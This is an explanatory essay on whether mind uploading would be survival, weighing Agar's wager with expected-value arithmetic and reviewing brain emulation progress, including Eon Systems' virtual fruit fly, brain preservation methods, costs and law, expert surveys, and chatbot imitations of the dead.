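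In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, 23% of those they had invited. Of the about 1,000 who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death and 28% that it is survival, while 18% gave another answer. Opinion on the teletransporter was more evenly divided, with 40% for death and 35% for survival.

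The difference between the two questions probably reflects doubts about machine consciousness, since a replica on Mars has an ordinary living brain. In the same survey, only 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. So some of those who called uploading death may still have thought a person could survive as a copy. Philosophers' answers also depend heavily on their theory of identity. In the 2009 survey, 67% of those with a psychological view thought people would survive the teletransporter, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

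Research on the public has mostly asked whether people approve of uploading. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Kaj_Sotala, 2018) describes four studies with 952 participants. People who cared more about purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn uploading, while those who were anxious about death, knew a lot of science fiction or condemned suicide tended to accept it. The finding about suicide suggests that many people who approve of uploading see it as a way to stay alive.

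*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* reports that the public has become more favourable to uploading in recent years, and that more people say they would upload if their body was dying. The study's participants explored a website about two fictional characters who had uploaded, which may have made the idea more appealing. People interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, are even more enthusiastic. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today.

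### Agar's wager

The student may have to decide before philosophers agree. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) treats the decision as a bet and argues that she should refuse. He models it on Pascal's Wager and calls it Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who denied that computers can think. If she keeps her brain, she lives whether or not computers can think. If she uploads and destroys it, she gains enormous powers if Kurzweil is right that they can, but dies if Searle is right. Agar thinks she should stay in her body even if she is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right.

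The bet can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that she survives the upload, U the value of her uploaded life and B the value of the biological life she gives up. If death counts as zero, she should upload only if

p × U > B

The blog post *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) similarly reads Agar's crucial premise as a comparison of expected payoffs. Agar's own example shows why his argument needs more than a small chance of death. If p, the chance that she survives uploading, is 80%, she should upload if her uploaded life would be more than 1.25 times as good as the life she gave up. In a reply also called *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy objects that "avoid anything that might kill you" is a useless rule, because too many actions might. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this objection because it weighs the risk against the reward.

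Agar did argue that the reward of superhuman intelligence is like a $100 million prize, which for most people isn't 100 times as good as a $1 million prize. Improvements that leave the brain alive could give the student health, a long life and a gift for languages, which is most of what she wants. An uploaded mind might also stop caring about what she cares about now. A parent may be just as horrified by the thought of no longer loving her children as by being unable to protect them.

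His wager is mainly about consciousness, but p has to account for everything that could go wrong. Suppose the student thinks there is a 90% chance that the copy is accurate, an 80% chance that an accurate copy would be conscious and a 50% chance that a conscious copy would be her. Then p is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, and the uploaded life would have to be almost three times as good as the one she gave up to justify the risk.

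Whether that is a good bet depends mostly on whether doctors can stop ageing. If they can't, she might have 40 years left. Suppose an upload would live for an average of 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom used for people who no longer age. If every year counts equally, p only has to exceed 40/1,400, or about 3%. But if doctors can stop ageing, she can expect 1,400 years in her own body, and uploading would add no expected years even if p were 100%.

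| Biological life given up | Uploaded life | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,400 years | More than 0.07% |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | More than 3% |
| 1,400 years | 1,400 years | No chance is high enough |
| 1,400 years | 2,800 years | More than 50% |
| 1,400 years | 14,000 years | More than 10% |

Once ageing is cured, no value of p justifies uploading unless it offers more than 1,400 years, or much better ones. So the medicine that makes it worth looking after her health now would also weaken her case for leaving her body later. Agar expected this medicine to arrive before uploading, because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. He made an exception to his case against uploading for people with a terminal illness, who have very little to lose.

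Extra length counts for even less if she discounts the future. At the 3% rate Bostrom tried, an endless uploaded life is worth barely more than 1,400 biological years. She would therefore have to be about 98% sure of surviving if the two lives were equally good, or about 49% sure if uploaded life were twice as good.

An upload might fit far more experience into each year by thinking faster. Agar warns that this speed could make it less likely to be conscious, since the fastest processes in the brain, such as those that keep people from falling over, are unconscious. Perhaps thoughts can happen too quickly to be experienced. Engineers could slow the upload down, but it would then lose much of its advantage.

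The student could also wait. If doctors had cured ageing, she would very probably live for another century, and scans might be far more accurate by then. But waiting wouldn't tell her whether earlier customers had survived, because every copy would say it had survived.

### Keeping the original

If the scan leaves the student's brain unharmed, she doesn't have to give up B. Copying is then worthwhile for her if p × U is greater than the cost of the copy, such as half her savings. On the branching view, copying is an excellent bet even if p is small. On Nozick's view, p is zero while she is alive, because she is her own closest continuer, so she would be paying for someone else's long life.

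The copy would also be a person with interests of its own. A commenter in a forum discussion of Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, warned that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. An aligned superintelligence might prevent that, but the student would have to trust it to do so for as long as any copy existed. Agar also doubts that people whose abilities stay roughly the same could coexist stably with uploads whose intelligence keeps growing.

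She could avoid some of these problems by storing the scan and not letting anyone run it until she died. DigiDave would then never meet BioDave, and she would have her full biological life first. If she died in an accident a week after the scan, the copy would wake up without any memory of that week. For Parfit, losing the week would be hardly worse than forgetting it. On the organism view, the student would be dead and the copy would be someone else.

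## Preserved brains and the emulated fruit fly

Nobody can yet make the brain scan that the student would store, or run such a scan as a whole brain emulation, a computer model of her particular brain detailed enough to do what the brain does. How long her body has to last depends partly on when both become possible. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress in five species and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

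### Wiring, recordings and computing power

An emulation starts with a connectome, which is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. AI traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The map shows which neurons connect, but not how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Researchers need recordings from living brains to work that out, and to check whether the finished model behaves like the original. They also need a computer with enough memory to hold all the connections and enough speed to update them.

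| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain | About 100, during surgery |

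Computing power is the smallest of the three problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain would need about 100 trillion calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single advanced AI chip is fast enough, though it has too little memory. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, and the largest supercomputers can already provide 1,200 times the speed and memory estimated for the mouse. Moving data between thousands of chips quickly enough may be harder, and the estimate would rise if neurons needed more detailed models.

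Mapping a brain's wiring is mostly a matter of money. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse map would cost $7 billion and a human map $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a similar Wellcome Trust estimate of $7–21 billion for correcting a mouse map by hand. If better AI brought the price down to a dollar a neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion, which a few rich governments could afford.

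Recording neural activity is the hardest part. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm. Mammal brains are too large and opaque for any known method to follow every cell, so researchers hope to learn from small animals the rules by which a neuron's structure determines its activity, then apply them to larger brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of data as the main barrier. It predicts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within a decade, for the low hundreds of millions of dollars each.

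The worm shows why a wiring map alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had the worm's map for 40 years, and their best models can make a virtual worm crawl in a realistic zigzag, but the models still can't reproduce everything a worm does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual worm neurons and measured the effects on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't directly connected to.

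### The fly that Eon built

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked across sand, stopped to clean itself and ate some banana. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In its announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, the company said that the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviour.

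Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. Eon combined parts that other scientists had already published. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. It uses a map of a real fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and treats each neuron as a simple spiking unit. Incoming signals raise or lower the unit's charge, which slowly leaks away. If the charge reaches a threshold, the unit fires and sends a signal to the neurons it connects to.

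Shiu's team fitted only one number to data, the strength of a single connection, which was the same throughout the brain. Even so, 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments on real flies, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about what a brain does.

Eon connected this brain to a simulated body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

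1. When the fly's leg touches sugar or virtual dust lands on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Signals spread through the wired-up brain.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. A body controller turns those commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

The wiring linked sugar to feeding and dust to grooming, but the walking came from a body controller already trained to imitate real flies. The simulated brain set only the body's speed and direction. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. Eon simulated none of these neurons. Its engineers chose partly by hand how strongly each descending neuron affected the body. They call the activity in the fly's visual system "decorative" because it hardly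 affected the behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script could have replaced the brain. If the script told the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk, the video would have looked much the same. The video is therefore very weak evidence of an upload, although Shiu's brain model had passed better tests before Eon gave it a body.

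Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. They left the worm's wiring fixed and trained an artificial network to translate its activity into leg movements. The fly walked, which shows that lifelike walking can come from the wrong brain. One reviewer noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the network may have found a real rhythm in the worm's brain and used it for walking. The sphinx also isn't an exact test of Eon's fly, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon set much of that link by hand. Shiu told The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

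Eon's fly also can't learn, because the strengths of its connections never change. A real fly begins to avoid an odour if it gets a shock whenever it smells it, but Eon's fly would keep walking towards the odour. It also never gets hungry or tired.

A better test of uploading would be to teach a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain and see whether the emulation avoids the odour too. Reading such a memory from the brain's wiring is still an open problem. Five experts discuss the obstacles in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025).

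### Newer maps

In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon left out. The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A future virtual fly could use it to control its own legs.

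The nerve cord may help control a fly's behaviour as well as carry out the brain's commands. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map of a fly's whole nervous system, published in June, which suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour. If so, a model of the brain alone leaves out some of what controls the fly. The same might be true of people to some degree, and an emulated person would need at least a simulated body to send the brain the signals it normally receives.

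Januszewski and Jain's team has also released a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and recorded activity from the same young zebrafish. Researchers need such datasets to learn how structure determines activity, but they have very few. Januszewski and Jain say modelling a human brain is still out of reach.

### How long a body would have to last

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked neuroscientists when various species would first be emulated. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a worm would be emulated by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance that a human would be emulated by 2075.

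The student is 25 in 2026, so she would be 74 in 2075 and 124 in 2125, two years older than the oldest person on record. The first emulation of a human might also come long before a service she could safely use.

A superintelligence could bring these dates forward by decades. AI already does most of the tracing, and better AI could also design microscopes and fit models to data. It would still need measurements from living brains, which take time to collect. If a superintelligence cured ageing first, the student could wait in her own body until uploading was possible. Her grandmother, who has about ten years left, probably needs either a very early cure or some way to be preserved after death.

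### Cooling to glass and chemical fixation

Brain preservation is meant to make that wait possible. Its practitioners call it biostasis and hope that future technology will revive the people they store. They use two main methods, sometimes together.

The older method cools the body until it turns to glass. Technicians pump a strong antifreeze through the blood vessels to replace much of the water, then cool the body to below about −120°C. The tissue becomes solid without forming ice crystals, which would tear cells apart. Because this doesn't bind the cells' molecules together, doctors might one day warm the brain and restart it. Researchers have revived nematode worms after preservation, and in 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had been stored as glass for up to 100 days. No one has revived a whole mammal preserved this way. The antifreeze is toxic,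 and it can shrink the brain so much that its connections become hard to see.

In chemical fixation, technicians pump an aldehyde into the brain, a chemical that quickly locks proteins in place. This preserves the wiring well enough to trace under a microscope, but no known biological method can make the cells work again. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians fix the brain first, then add antifreeze and cool it for long-term storage. This keeps the connectome and probably most of the brain's proteins and fats in place, but electrical activity stops.

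The loss of electrical activity in a preserved brain may not erase long-term memories. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply during heart operations that electrical activity across the brain stops, and the patients still have their memories when they wake up. Long-term memories must therefore depend on something more stable than electrical activity.

Fixation is the better choice for someone who expects to return as an emulation. Cooling without fixation makes more sense for someone who doubts an emulation would be the same person, since it leaves some hope of reviving the original brain. Molecular machines might be able to repair a fixed brain too, though nobody knows how to build them.

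### Price and law

Alcor in Arizona, the Cryonics Institute in Michigan and Tomorrow Bio in Europe offer cooling, and Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon offers fixation. The Cryonics Institute has charged about $28,000 for a whole body, not including a standby team at the bedside. Alcor has charged about $80,000 for a head and more than $200,000 for a whole body. Many customers pay through life insurance.

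The law makes good preservation difficult. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) say that technicians must wait until a person is legally dead in every jurisdiction they know of. The brain starts to deteriorate as soon as blood stops flowing, so the best time to begin preservation would be shortly before death, as laboratories do with animals. In 2018 the start-up Nectome proposed to do this for terminally ill people under California's assisted-dying law. The proposal caused an outcry, partly because the procedure itself would kill the person.

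A sudden death is worse for preservation because the body may lie undiscovered for hours or a coroner may order an autopsy. Some countries, such as France, don't allow storing bodies this way. Doctors also face unclear rules about what they may do before and after a patient's death, according to an epocrates report on a survey of 334 American physicians.

### What the experts expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 answered every compulsory question. The researchers asked how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation would hold enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

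They then asked about an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median estimate was 40% if its makers had the preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from that individual while it was alive. The 40% estimate applies to people who die before anyone can make such recordings.

About 71% of respondents agreed that memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But they disagreed about how much finer detail someone would need to read memories, and a map without the necessary detail would be useless, however complete it was otherwise.

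The sample may not represent neuroscientists. Most respondents came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference, where people may be more comfortable with the idea of a brain on a computer. Only 7% of those invited from these lists replied, compared with 12% of the memory researchers invited separately. The memory researchers gave a lower median for decoding, 30% compared with 50%, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Two of the three authors work in brain preservation. The team told invitees only that the survey was about memory, which reduced one source of bias. The questions also assumed perfect preservation, which no customer can count on.

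McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in biostasis more practical questions. They invited 46 people, mainly through their own contacts and a biostasis conference, and 22 replied. The researchers expect people in this field to be more optimistic than other scientists.

One question asked how long after the heart stops it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of a brain's connections, even with advanced future technology, if cooling began within minutes. Most respondents thought there was an even chance that this point came between a few hours and a few days after death. The largest group of answers fell between 12 and 24 hours, so even enthusiasts have little hope for someone found after a week.

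Respondents were also asked when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use, based on an indirect measure of success such as intact wiring. Eight of the 22 didn't know. Among the 14 who answered, the median fell between 2060 and 2100, and two said never. Most respondents thought reversible preservation of a whole mammal was decades away. They considered emulation the route most likely to be developed first for people preserved today, but they disagreed about whether it would really bring anyone back.

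### Whether preservation is a good bet

In Agar's wager, the student risked the biological life she could otherwise have had. Someone whose brain is preserved after death has no biological life left to lose, so even a small chance of revival could be worth something.

Suppose her grandmother thinks there is a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain holds enough information, a 30% chance that hers will be well preserved, a 30% chance that someone will keep it safe and emulate it, and a 50% chance that the emulation would be her. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. If revival brought 1,400 years of life, the expected gain would be about 25 years.

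The multiplication is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. *How likely is brain preservation to work?* points out that the steps depend heavily on whether the basic idea is sound. If scientists read a memory from a preserved mouse brain, for example, many more people would want preservation, and companies would have more money to store brains and more reason to revive them. Someone who ignored this could underestimate the odds.

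Besides costing money, preservation might require the grandmother to spend her last days near a team of technicians instead of at home with her family. A person could reasonably refuse a 1.8% chance on those terms, or accept it if the price were low and her family didn't mind.

### Saving a person as data

Some people try to save a person without saving the brain. Ray Kurzweil kept boxes of his dead father's letters and papers and later used his father's writing to build a chatbot. After Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a program on thousands of his text messages so that his friends could talk to it. Language models have made such imitations much better. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as people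 matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

Even people who know someone's work well can mistake a model's answers for that person's. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and mixed each of his answers with four from the model. Experts on his work picked out the real answer only about half the time. Dennett was alive at the time, and nobody thought that switching off the program would harm him. If the program had kept running after his death, it would have been no more Dennett than before.

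Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar example to explain the difference between a simulation and an emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary learns to produce similar sentences, while an emulation would reproduce the brain processes that led to them. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation could remember the event or report that it had forgotten.

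A diary leaves out nearly everything. If Zheng and Meister are right that people act at about ten bits per second, a complete record of what the student does in 60 years of waking life would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Her neocortex alone has about 164 trillion connections. At one bit each, recording them would take about 20 terabytes, more than 12,000 times as much. Much of this may be redundant, but a great many different brains could still have produced the same diary.

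That is why a good imitation of someone's speech is weak evidence of survival. Engineers train the model to sound like the student, so it will sound like her whether or not anything else about her remains. Suppose her friends think there is a 1% chance that she has survived in the program. They also think the program has a 95% chance of sounding right if she has survived and a 90% chance if she hasn't. After a convincing conversation, they should raise their estimate only from 1% to about 1.05%. Similarly, the virtual fly's walk was weak evidence because its body controller would have made it walk like a fly with almost any brain.

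An emulation made from a scan could provide better evidence, as long as nobody had trained it on her words. If it knew where she had hidden a tin of coins when she was eight, and she had never told anyone or written it down, the scan must have captured at least one memory. An imitation could pass this test only by luck, though passing still wouldn't settle whether the emulation was her. Engineers might also use her letters and recordings to repair damaged parts of a preserved brain, and anything they added that way couldn't be used to check the result. If she keeps an archive, she should leave a few memories out of it so that they can be used for testing.
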